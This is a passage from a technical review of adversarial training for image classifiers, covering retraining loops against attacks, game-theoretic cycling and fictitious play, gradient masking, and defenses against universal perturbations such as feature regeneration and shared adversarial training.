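| Rounds, latest perturbations only | $R(K+2E)$ | 200 |
| Rounds, average over all perturbations so far | $RK + ER(R+3)/2$ | 300 |
| Rounds, worst case over all perturbations so far | $R(K+2E)$, plus $ER(R-1)/2$ forward passes | 200, plus 100 forward passes |

In the "average" variant, the defender lowers the mean loss over the whole pool. In the "worst case" variant, the defender finds the round whose perturbations currently do the most damage in each epoch and trains on those. Finding that round takes extra forward passes but no extra gradients. A stricter version would pick the worst stored perturbation for each image separately.

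Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per batch on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, and trained only on perturbed images, so training took about 8 and 41 times as much computation as usual, respectively. They saw no point in restarting the attack several times per batch, because each image gets a new random starting point in the next epoch. For random purifiers, running the 750-gradient attack from *TARO* in every batch would make training take about 750 times as much computation.

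### A game with two channels

A small invented game shows how retraining can go on forever. Suppose an attacker can put a perturbation in one of two channels of an image, A or B, and the defender can filter one channel well or both moderately well. The table gives the defended model's accuracy in each case.

| Defense | Attack through A | Attack through B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Filter B | 0.2 | 0.9 |
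| Compromise filter | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ignoring the compromise for now, suppose the attack on the undefended classifier used channel A. The defender trains filter A and measures 0.9 accuracy on those perturbations. The secondary attack switches to channel B, and accuracy drops to 0.2. The defender retrains on the new perturbations, which produces filter B, and measures 0.9 accuracy on them. The next attack goes back to channel A. This cycle continues however many times the defender retrains, with accuracy at 0.9 on each retest and 0.2 under each new attack. A defender who had kept the first set of perturbations would notice the problem in the second round, because filter B has only 0.2 accuracy on them.

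A defender who trains only on the latest attack never chooses the compromise filter, because it scores 0.6 on that attack and the best single-channel filter scores 0.9. The compromise does help a defender who trains on all the attacks so far. On the pool {A, B}, each single-channel filter averages 0.55 with a worst case of 0.2, while the compromise scores 0.6 on both measures, so average and worst-case training both choose it.

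The attacker now does equally well through either channel. If the next attack uses A, the pool becomes {A, B, A}. A repeated attack can't change the worst case, so worst-case training keeps the compromise. But filter A now averages $(0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 \approx 0.667$, so average training returns to filter A, and the next attack reduces accuracy to 0.2 through channel B.

This can continue indefinitely. Filter A has a higher average than the compromise whenever more than 4/7 of the pool uses channel A. If the attacker uses A every time the compromise is in place, average training returns to filter A in three of every seven rounds, and accuracy under the newest attack averages 0.43. If the attacker instead chose at random between equally good channels, the pool would even out and the defender would eventually stay with the compromise. The defender can also avoid the problem by not adding the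 same attack to the pool twice.

The game assumes that a compromise exists, but a real model may be too small to learn one. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained on PGD perturbations gave every image the same label, even though they learned to classify well when trained on clean images. Larger networks reached a lower min-max loss.

### Alternating best responses in a linear model

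Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that training on the latest perturbations can alternate forever in a very simple classifier. They treat the loop as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players take turns, each making the best response to the other's latest move.

Their linear classifier labels an input $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Training minimizes the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. The features are independent given the label, and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i| \leq \epsilon$, because the attacker can then move its mean to zero or past it.

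The worst perturbation for weights $w$ is $-y\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is the same for every input with the same label. For example, suppose a feature has $\mu_i = 0.01$ and the budget is 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.02 from it in class $+1$, and its mean there becomes $-0.01$. Negative values now indicate class $+1$ in the perturbed data, so the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then adds 0.02 instead, the mean becomes 0.03, and the next classifier makes the weight positive again. Each retrained classifier uses the perturbation to predict the label, which fails as soon as the attacker reacts to the new weights.

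This matters only if the classifier relies on such features. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if the data has one fairly reliable feature and enough weak ones whose means are below half the budget, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The classifier is the same in every equilibrium and gives every non-robust feature zero weight. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature only far enough to make its mean zero, so the feature no longer carries information about the label. A full-strength shift would do no more damage to this classifier, and it would make the feature informative again with its sign reversed.

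The worst perturbation has a formula in this model, so a defender can substitute it into the min-max objective and minimize that objective directly. Balcan and colleagues prove that this also gives non-robust features zero weight. They compared direct minimization with alternating responses on synthetic data with 2,000 weak features and one feature that matches the label 70% of the time. The classifier trained by alternating responses had 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% robust accuracy. The one trained by direct minimization had 70% on both, which is what the 70% feature alone can provide.

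They also trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on MNIST, with a budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% for direct min-max training and 20% for alternating responses. With only one gradient step per round, the two methods performed about equally well. The alternating method's robust accuracy was 10% lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20% lower with three. This fits the explanation from Danskin's theorem, since each extra step trains on perturbations that are further out of date.

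Balcan and colleagues' result is more relevant to defenders who retrain fully in each round than to those who use the method of Mądry and colleagues, which takes only one training step per set of perturbations. Balcan and colleagues present the result as a problem with adversarial training in general, including that method, but their own experiment showed little difference with one step. The result also assumes that both players find exact best responses, which they can't do with deep networks, and Balcan and colleagues leave that case to future research.

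### Fictitious play

Game theorists have studied a remedy for this kind of cycling since 1951, when George Brown proposed fictitious play. In each round, each player chooses the action that would do best against all the other's past actions, weighted by how often each occurred. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in any zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the frequencies of the players' actions converge to the set of Nash equilibria.

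Average training over all past perturbations is the defender's half of fictitious play. The attacker's half would be to look for perturbations that do well against all past versions of the defense, but the retraining loop attacks only the newest version. Robinson's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the loop, which is why average training could keep returning to filter A in the channel game. If both players used fictitious play there, the defender would eventually choose the compromise in nearly every round.

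The theorem is also about frequencies, so it doesn't guarantee that the last model is good. If the equilibrium mixes several defenses, the defender would have to store the models from all rounds and choose one at random for each prediction. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) adapted fictitious play to train classifiers against universal perturbations.

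Play can converge to the set of equilibria without settling at one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) studies a game with the structure of the channel game, among others. In this game, the defender has one good response to each of two attacks and a third that does equally well against both. In the channel game, the attacker is in equilibrium with any mix that uses channel A between 3/7 and 4/7 of the time. Moon proves that when a player has a range of equilibria like this, and all of them use every action, the player's frequencies never stop moving if they start outside the range, however the player breaks ties. The defender therefore keeps going back to a single-channel filter, but less and less often.

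Fictitious play can also be extremely slow. Researchers measure its progress by the duality gap, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. The gap is zero at an equilibrium. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after $t$ rounds the gap is at most proportional to $t^{-1/2}$. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructed, for every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, a game with a gap of order $t^{-1/k}$. The game for $k = 4$ has 20 actions per player, and halving its gap takes 16 times as many rounds.

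They built these games to be slow, and nobody has shown that games between attacks and defenses behave the same way. But even at Karlin's rate, halving the gap would take four times as many rounds, and each round means attacking every training image and retraining the model. Smoothed versions of fictitious play have better guarantees for the average payoff, but Balcan and colleagues cite a proof that the players' actual choices can still cycle.

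### A guarantee when the attack finds nothing new

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, prove a result about the retraining loop. Their setting is closer to spam filtering than to image recognition. Inputs are benign or malicious, and the sender of a malicious input changes it to look benign while keeping the cost of the changes low. The defender trains a classifier, computes the attacker's response for every malicious training example, adds any new responses to the training data, and retrains on all of it. The loop stops when a round produces no new responses.

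Suppose it stops with weights $\bar\theta$. Write $R(\theta)$ for the total training loss when the attacker responds to weights $\theta$, and $N_i$ for the altered versions of example $x_i$ in the pool. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, which is the same in the last two expressions, the proof comes down to

$$\min_{\theta} R(\theta) \;\leq\; R(\bar\theta) \;\leq\; \sum_i \sum_{x' \in \{x_i\} \cup N_i} L(F_{\bar\theta}(x'),\, y_i)$$

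The second inequality holds because the loop stops only when the attacker's best response to the final classifier is already in the pool. The sum on the right therefore includes the loss from that response, and the other losses in the sum can't be negative. So the defender can calculate an upper bound on the training loss under attack. The bound is no longer guaranteed if the defender removes old perturbations from the pool or gives them less weight to restore the balance between benign and malicious examples.

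The channel game shows that the loop can settle on a bad defense even when the guarantee holds. With the numbers above, the errors on the pool {A, B} add up to $0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9$ for either single-channel filter and $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$ for the compromise. Training therefore produces the compromise, the next attack is already in the pool, and the loop stops with 0.6 accuracy under attack. If the compromise had an accuracy of only 0.5, its errors would add up to 1.0, and training would produce a single-channel filter instead. The best attack on that filter is also already in the pool, so the loop would stop with 0.2 accuracy under attack. The guarantee would still hold, since the error rate of 0.8 is below the filter's total of 0.9, but worst-case training on the same pool would have reached 0.5 accuracy.

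The theorem also needs assumptions that are hard to meet for image classifiers:

- The attack must find the attacker's exact best response. Li and colleagues prove a weaker version for an attack that sometimes misses it, with an extra error term that depends on how often this happens. For a deep network, that frequency is unknown.
- The loop must stop. It always does if the number of possible perturbations is finite, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, or more than $10^{3700}$ perturbations.
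- The bound applies to the training examples, and a model can do much worse on new ones.

In their experiments, the loop stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. They tested logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks on MNIST and on the Enron emails, a public collection often used to study spam filters. The retrained classifiers remained accurate under attack almost regardless of how easily the attacker could make changes, and they lost little or no accuracy on unaltered data. On a reduced problem with 30 features, retraining did almost as well as an earlier algorithm by Li and Vorobeychik that directly minimizes the loss under attack. These problems are much easier than defending a deep network on photographs, but the results show that the loop can settle quickly in practice.

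### Training that weakens the attack

Unlike fixed perturbations, recomputed ones depend on the model's current weights, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack instead of making the model more robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) shows this for training on one-step attacks, which defenders used on large datasets because PGD required too much compute. The best-known one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that should raise the loss.

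A flexible model can achieve a low loss on such perturbations in two ways. It can have no damaging perturbation within the budget, or it can have a loss surface so sharply curved around each training image that the gradient there points in a useless direction. In the second case

$$L(F_{\theta}(x + r_{\text{one-step}}),\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|r\| \leq \epsilon} L(F_{\theta}(x + r),\, y)$$

and the training loss looks equally good. This is gradient masking that the defender never intended.

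Tramèr and colleagues tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, before and after training on one-step perturbations. The perturbation budget was 16/256. The table shows error rates, so higher numbers are better for the attacker.

| Attack | Error, standard training | Error, one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random move, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
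| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Strongest attack transferred from other networks | 51.2% | 40.8% |

The network has become almost immune to the attack used in training. But the error rises from 26.6% to 64.8% if the attacker first moves the image by half the budget in a random direction, away from the point where the gradient is misleading. Transferred perturbations also do more damage than the white-box one-step attack, a sign that the white-box attack is weak. On the retrained network, a random move followed by one gradient step works better than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image is less useful to the attacker than a random direction.

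The one-step perturbations computed on the retrained network were also less effective against other, undefended networks. If training had only taught the network to resist such perturbations, they should still have worked on the undefended ones.

Ensemble adversarial training, the remedy that Tramèr and colleagues propose, alternates at random between perturbations computed on the current network and perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. Training can't weaken the fixed networks' perturbations, and computing them once in advance can reduce the computation needed during training. For Inception v3, the error under the strongest transferred attack fell from 40.8% to about 34%. But the network did about as badly as before against white-box attacks that take two steps or begin with a random step. The first objective has the same limitation, since fixed perturbations don't change with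 the defense.

The larger of Tramèr and colleagues' networks, Inception ResNet v2, was a baseline in a 2017 competition that ranked defenses by average accuracy over all submitted attacks. The winning defense averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% against some attacks. The defense with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to that network.

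Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) come closer to a second round in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. They compute perturbations on a network that already has a defense, then train a new network from scratch on these fixed perturbations and on one-step perturbations computed on the new network itself.

Their reason is that perturbations transfer best between networks trained in the same way. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step perturbations, with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 55.8% under multi-step perturbations computed on an undefended network, and 28.5% under those computed on another network with the same defense. Perturbations from a defended copy therefore approximate a secondary attack better, and training can't weaken them because the copy is fixed. Their full method, which also trains the network to respond similarly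 to the clean and perturbed versions of an image, improved accuracy under multi-step attacks but lowered it under one-step attacks.

Training on multi-step attacks reduces the problem of misleading gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 50.0% under that attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so the training hadn't just disabled the shorter attack. The networks they trained on FGSM with large perturbations had no robustness to PGD.

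A defender can watch for gradient masking during training by comparing the loss on one-step perturbations with the loss on PGD perturbations. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the two losses start out similar when a network trains on FGSM and move far apart once gradient masking sets in, but they stay close throughout PGD training.

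## Retraining against universal perturbations

A defender can store a universal perturbation and add it to every training image, so the retraining loop is simple to run. Computing a universal perturbation takes much longer than computing an image-specific one, so some defenders have trained on a small pool of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in the paper that introduced universal perturbations, and the classifier stopped improving after one round.

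### Fine-tuning on a pool of ten

They build a pattern $v$ one image at a time, starting from a blank. If $v$ already changes the classifier's label for image $x_i$, they move on to the next image. Otherwise they find the smallest extra change that takes the image across the classifier's decision boundary, add it to the pattern, and project the result back inside the budget:

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \;\text{ such that }\; f(x_i + v + r) \neq f(x_i), \qquad v \leftarrow \Pi_B(v + \Delta v_i)$$

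The method goes through the images repeatedly until the fooling ratio reaches a target. It finds each $\Delta v_i$ with DeepFool, an earlier image-specific attack, so later papers call it the DeepFool-based attack. A different image order gives a different pattern. Five patterns for the GoogLeNet classifier were almost perpendicular to one another, with normalized inner products of at most 0.1.

The retraining experiment began with ten patterns computed for VGG-F. The network was then fine-tuned for five epochs. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten patterns, chosen at random. A new pattern computed for the fine-tuned network, with the same size limit of 10 levels out of 255, had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% for the original network. After a second round, with ten new patterns and five more epochs, the ratio was 80.0%. Further rounds never lowered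 it below 76.2%.

The rise from 76.2% to 80.0% could be chance, because the result depends on the order of the images and the paper gives one figure per round. The second round also seems to have used only the new pool. In that case the network may have lost some of its resistance to the first ten patterns, as in the channel game. Testing the first pool on the twice-tuned network would have shown whether it had, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

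In *Defending against Universal Perturbations with Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) suggest that the network overfits to the pool, since the patterns stay the same while the weights change. In another experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the direction of the smallest perturbation that fools CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier, for each of many images. These directions were strongly correlated. A random pattern built from the 100 leading directions changed the label of nearly 38% of new images, while a completely random pattern of the same length changed 10%. A pool of ten patterns can cover at most ten dimensions, so if VGG-F is similar, a network that learns to ignore those ten still has many other weak directions.

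To limit overfitting, they scaled the pattern for each training image to the smallest strength that changed the label, which they found less prone to overfitting than adding the pattern at full strength. But for most images, the network probably trained on a weaker pattern than the attacker would use. Error on clean images still rose slightly.

### The Perturbation Rectifying Network

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) puts a purifier in front of an unchanged classifier. The purifier, called the Perturbation Rectifying Network, consists of five residual blocks between convolutional layers and is trained on clean and perturbed images. A separate detector flags the images that need rectifying. The training perturbations are computed by attacking the undefended classifier, and synthetic ones are then derived from them, so the defense is again trained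 on fixed perturbations.

The rectifier works well against patterns like those it was trained on and much less well against others. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested it on GoogLeNet with patterns from their own attack. The rectifier did very poorly, worse than several simple input transformations.

The rectifier's performance also depends on the strength of the pattern. Borkar and colleagues measured it by restoration accuracy, which is accuracy on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean images. A network that kept its clean accuracy but got every perturbed image wrong would still score 0.5. On CaffeNet, the rectifier scored 0.936 against patterns of 10 levels but 0.603 at 15 levels, barely above the undefended network's 0.543. Those attacks were all oblivious. When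 Borkar and colleagues computed a 10-level pattern through the rectifier and CaffeNet together, the fooling ratio was 0.87, close to the 0.9 for CaffeNet alone.

### Repairing features inside the classifier

Borkar and colleagues put their own defense inside the classifier and retrained it on attacks against itself. They start from the observation that some convolutional filters react to a perturbation more than others. A filter's output at one position is a weighted sum of nearby input values. If no input value moves by more than $\epsilon$, the output can't move by more than $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights:

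$$\|e_m\|_\infty \leq \|W_m\|_1 \,\|r\|_\infty$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation, $W_m$ contains the weights of filter $m$, and $e_m$ is the change in its output. For a filter with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the absolute values sum to 1, so a perturbation of 10 levels can change the output by at most 10. They rank the filters in each layer by this sum and treat the top half as the most vulnerable.

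To check the ranking, they took 1,000 images and removed the perturbation's effect from the top half of the filters in the first layer only. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation had reduced accuracy from 58% to 10%, and this restored it to 56%. GoogLeNet and VGG-16 also recovered to within two points of their clean accuracy. But the perturbations in this test were computed on the undefended network. The bound on a perturbation's effect is smaller for the other filters, but it isn't zero, so an attacker who knows which filters the defense repairs can target the rest.

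The defense adds a small trainable network, called a feature regeneration unit, to each of at most six layers. Each unit has four convolutional layers and a skip connection. It repairs the outputs of the top half of the filters and leaves the others unchanged. The classifier's weights stay frozen while the units train on clean and perturbed images using the classification loss. The units first train on fixed perturbations, as Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder did, although the autoencoder did not use a classification loss.

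To get enough of these, Borkar and colleagues compute 25 patterns with the DeepFool-based attack and synthesize 2,000 more from them. They start from a blank pattern and repeatedly blend in a random original $v_{\text{new}}$ with a random weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$v_{\text{syn}} \leftarrow \alpha\, v_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{syn}}$$

The process stops when the blend's $\ell_2$ norm exceeds the smallest $\ell_2$ norm among the original patterns. Blending patterns within the $\ell_\infty$ budget gives a pattern that is also within it, so no projection is necessary.

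This is fast but adds little variety, because every blend lies in the space spanned by the 25 originals. The stopping rule reduces the variety further. An equal blend of two perpendicular patterns has only about 71% of their length, so blending continues until one original dominates. If the 25 patterns are nearly perpendicular, as the five for GoogLeNet were, many of the 2,000 must be close copies of an original.

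Still, the lack of variety did little harm against oblivious attacks, which ignore the defense. With a pattern of 10 levels, the defense raised accuracy on ImageNet from 10.9% to 54.2% for CaffeNet and from 27.0% to 76.1% for ResNet-152, a much deeper network. On clean images, the undefended networks had accuracies of 56.4% and 79%, respectively. Against six universal attacks that the defense hadn't been trained on, its restoration accuracy was between 0.840 and 0.976.

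### The secondary attack on CaffeNet

After this first training, Borkar and colleagues compute new patterns against the defended network and train the units further on them. They then attack the retrained network again. On CaffeNet, the DeepFool-based attack reached a fooling ratio of at most 0.42 in 600 attack epochs. The same attack reached its target of 0.85 on the undefended network in fewer than two epochs.

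The result of 0.42 is 52%, or 45 percentage points, lower than the 0.87 for the Perturbation Rectifying Network. They understate the reduction as 48%, which is 0.42 as a percentage of 0.87.

A fooling ratio of 0.42 is harder to translate into accuracy, because CaffeNet gets about 44% of clean images wrong and a change from one wrong label to another counts as fooling. If the retrained network is still right on 56% of clean images, its accuracy under attack could be as low as 14% or almost unchanged. Borkar and colleagues report neither its accuracy under this attack nor its accuracy on clean images.

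The attack had probably converged after 600 epochs, but a different attack might do better. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) compared the DeepFool-based attack with a simpler one of their own. The simpler attack takes gradient steps that raise the average loss over a batch of images, and caps each image's loss so that a few badly misclassified images can't dominate the average. Both attacks used the same 5,000 ImageNet images, ten passes and a budget of 10 levels.

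| Network | Clean accuracy | Under the DeepFool-based attack | Under the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v1 | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% |

The gradient attack was also about 20 times faster on the first network and 6 times faster on the second. Both networks were undefended, so the table doesn't show how well the gradient attack would work on the retrained CaffeNet. It does show that the DeepFool-based attack can miss much better patterns, so 0.42 is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

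### The secondary attack on ResNet-152

On ResNet-152, Borkar and colleagues used stochastic PGD, a gradient attack that also fits one pattern to batches of images. They retrained the defense on patterns computed against both the original network and the defended one. The retrained defense had 73.1% accuracy under a new secondary attack, the highest of the defenses they compared.

Their other results provide a check on this attack. A defense's average accuracy over clean and perturbed images is its restoration accuracy multiplied by the original network's clean accuracy of 79%. The first two columns of figures below show this average for oblivious attacks, and the last shows accuracy on perturbed images alone. All the patterns have a budget of 10 levels.

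| Defense on ResNet-152 | Average, oblivious DeepFool-based attack | Average, oblivious stochastic PGD | Perturbed images only, secondary stochastic PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser of Liao and colleagues | 58.4% | 73.6% | 68.9% |
| Adversarial training | 61.5% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 64.7% | 64.4% | 64.1% |
| Feature regeneration (retrained for the last column) | 77.6% | 77.1% | 73.1% |

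Under oblivious PGD, the denoiser's accuracy averaged 73.6% across clean and perturbed images, so its accuracy on clean images must be at least that high, assuming the perturbation didn't make it more accurate. Under the oblivious DeepFool-based attack, the average was only 58.4%, so it classified at most about 43% of the perturbed images correctly. A white-box attacker could use the same perturbation, so the 68.9% left by the secondary attack overstates the denoiser's white-box accuracy by at least 25 points.

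The attack also seems slightly too weak on the adversarially trained network, where it left more accuracy than the average under either oblivious attack. It doesn't show this sign of weakness on the regeneration defense, where it left 73.1% accuracy, compared with 76.1% under the oblivious DeepFool-based attack. But an attack that fails so clearly on one defense is poor evidence that another is robust. The denoiser's gradients don't explain the failure, since Athalye and Carlini broke the denoiser with plain PGD.

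The comparison also lists 72.7% for the shared adversarial training of Mummadi and colleagues, copied from their paper because no public code existed. The figure appears to be a mistake. Their paper reports 72.74%, but as accuracy on *clean* images, for a different network and only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Borkar and colleagues also don't give the number of rounds or the number of new patterns in each. They compare the retrained defense with other defenses but don't discuss how its earlier version, trained only on oblivious patterns, performs under a secondary attack. This leaves it unclear how much of the improvement comes from retraining and how much from the design. On each network, the final secondary attack was the same type as the one used for retraining, so the defense never faced an unfamiliar type.

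They ran one gray-box test, computing patterns on a defended CaffeNet or ResNet-152 and trying them on three other defended networks. Restoration accuracy stayed between 0.889 and 0.963. An attacker who knows the architecture could do better by training a copy of the target network and its defense.

### Updating the pattern throughout training

A defender can avoid a fixed pool by changing the pattern as the weights change. For universal perturbations, the min-max objective is

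$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|v\| \leq \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_{\theta}(x + v),\, y)\right]$$

The maximum is now outside the average, because the attacker has to choose one $v$ for all images. Computing the best $v$ from scratch for every batch would take far too long, and Pérolat and colleagues ruled it out for that reason. Shafahi and colleagues found a way around this. They keep a single pattern throughout training and give it one gradient step per batch:

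$$v \leftarrow \Pi_B\left(v + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{batch}}\left[\nabla_v L(f_\theta(x+v), y)\right]\right)\right)$$

The step is as large as the whole budget, so two steps can take a pixel from one limit to the other. If the network learns to resist the current pattern, the pattern can change almost completely within two batches. When the steps used the gradient itself instead of its sign, the pattern hardly lowered accuracy during training, and the finished network was less robust.

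This doubles the computation needed for ordinary training. A more efficient version gets the gradients for both the weights and the pattern from the same backward pass, so it adds almost no computation. After training, the researchers attacked each network with newly computed patterns, using a budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under a new universal attack |
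|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, image-specific PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, universal training | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, low-cost universal training | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet, ordinary training | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet, universal training | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet, low-cost universal training | 48.4% | 28.3% |

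These results are easier to trust than those for feature regeneration because the attack had beaten the DeepFool-based attack on undefended networks, and the defense adds no component that could interfere with the attacker's gradient. The DeepFool-based attack was again weaker, leaving the universally trained CIFAR-10 network with 93.3% accuracy. However, the final attack resembles the one used in training, and AlexNet lost about seven points of clean accuracy. All the experiments in this section date from 2016 to 2020, so later attacks could lower the figures further.

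### Sharing a pattern within a batch

Mummadi and colleagues modify ordinary adversarial training by splitting each batch into groups of $s$ images and computing one perturbation per group with PGD. With $s = 1$, this is the image-specific method of Mądry and colleagues. As $s$ grows, each perturbation has to work on more images and becomes more like a universal one. If the attack finds the worst perturbation for each group, the training loss on perturbed images falls as $s$ increases but remains an upper bound on the loss under the most damaging universal perturbation. Training with larger groups therefore prepares the model for a threat closer to universal perturbations and sacrifices less accuracy on clean images. The amount of computation is the same for every $s$.

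Robustness here is the size, in brightness levels, of the smallest pattern that makes the network wrong on 75% of images. The undefended CIFAR-10 network had 93.3% clean accuracy and a robustness of 14.9. With groups of 64, one network reached 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, and another reached 44.1 with 89.9% clean accuracy. A network trained against image-specific perturbations had almost the same clean accuracy, 89.7%, and reached 38.1.

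Small differences in these numbers may not mean much, because each is the smallest pattern that one search found. For instance, image-specific training with a budget of 22 levels gave a robustness of 93, while budgets of 18 and 26 gave 56 and 64. The search probably missed a smaller pattern for the network trained with a budget of 22.

Mummadi and colleagues also reran the experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on CIFAR-10 for five rounds, each with a new pool of ten patterns and five epochs of training. At any given clean accuracy, networks from both image-specific and shared training were more robust than those from these rounds, whether the final attack was stochastic PGD or DeepFool-based. Shared training took 189 seconds per epoch, compared with 3,118 for the fixed pools. Part of that difference comes from the slow DeepFool-based attack, which a defender could replace with a faster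 one.

### Training on every past pattern

Pérolat and colleagues keep all past patterns instead of replacing them. Storing every past classifier as well, as proper fictitious play requires, would take too much memory, so they train a single network on the average of all the past classifiers' objectives. In round $n$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left[L(f, \mathcal{D}_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i} \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} L(f, \mathcal{D}_j)\right]$$

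where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the clean training set and $\mathcal{D}_j$ is the same set with pattern $j$ added.

This formula gives older patterns much more weight because they appear in more of the past objectives. In the tenth round, clean images have 36% of the weight, the first pattern has 17.5%, and the newest has 0.9%. A new pattern therefore takes many rounds to have much influence on the network, even if it is useful. This slow response may prevent the cycling seen in the channel game.

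They test the network after each round with a new pattern that it hasn't trained on, so each measurement is a secondary attack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16 levels, they report that their method made the network robust, while image-specific adversarial training gave no robustness. They think image-specific training failed because 16 levels is a much larger budget than people normally use for it.

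Mummadi and colleagues found the opposite. In tests with stochastic PGD, image-specific training was more robust than fictitious play at the same clean accuracy, even though they also trained with budgets as large as 26 levels. One possible reason is that they fine-tuned a network that already classified clean images well, which may make training with large perturbations easier. Under the DeepFool-based attack, they report only that shared training with groups of 64 beat fictitious play. Their version of fictitious play also differs from the original, since it picks each training pattern with equal probability from all those computed so far, but they say it gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

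### Image-specific attacks on the same networks

An image-specific attacker can use any universal pattern and many other perturbations, so robust accuracy against image-specific attacks can't be higher than against universal ones, and it can be far lower. Shafahi and colleagues attacked their universally trained CIFAR-10 network with 20-step PGD, and its accuracy fell to 17.2%. Another version, trained with a different update rule for the pattern, had 91.6% accuracy under universal attack and only 2.6% under PGD.

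Mummadi and colleagues measured the same trade-off on street scenes, using a network that labels every pixel. The attacker tried to make the network output a chosen, unrelated scene. With a universal pattern, this took about 20 levels on the undefended network, 63 after image-specific training and 112 after shared training. With a separate perturbation for each image, it took 11 levels after image-specific training and 5.9 after shared training.

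They explain that an image-specific perturbation can weaken features already in a picture, such as the edge of a window, and add features of the target scene. A universal pattern can't erase the details of pictures the attacker hasn't seen, so it can only add features. Shared training therefore mostly teaches the network to resist added features, and the network remains vulnerable to attacks that remove existing ones.

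Borkar and colleagues report no image-specific secondary attack on feature regeneration. They consider such attacks less likely in realistic vision applications, but their figures of 0.42 and 73.1% apply only to an attacker who uses the same pattern on every image.

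## Retraining preprocessing defenses against image-specific attacks

Gu and Rigazio found in 2014 that putting an autoencoder in front of a classifier could make the combination easier to attack than the classifier alone. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, observed the same problem in modern denoisers, even when the classifier was already robust, and called it the robustness degradation effect. They then retrained a denoiser on image-specific attacks computed through it. Retraining removed almost all of the harm, but the denoiser still added almost no robustness beyond the classifier's own.

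### Denoisers that weaken a robust classifier

Zhou and colleagues tested three denoisers on CIFAR-10. APE-G is a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. HGD is Liao and colleagues' denoiser, which Athalye and Carlini broke with plain PGD. NRP is a purifier trained without labels. All three had been trained on oblivious perturbations.

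The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. Without a denoiser, it had 43.29% accuracy under 40-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. When the attack was computed through the denoiser as well, accuracy fell to 27.35% with APE-G, 13.71% with NRP and 7.86% with HGD. The denoisers changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

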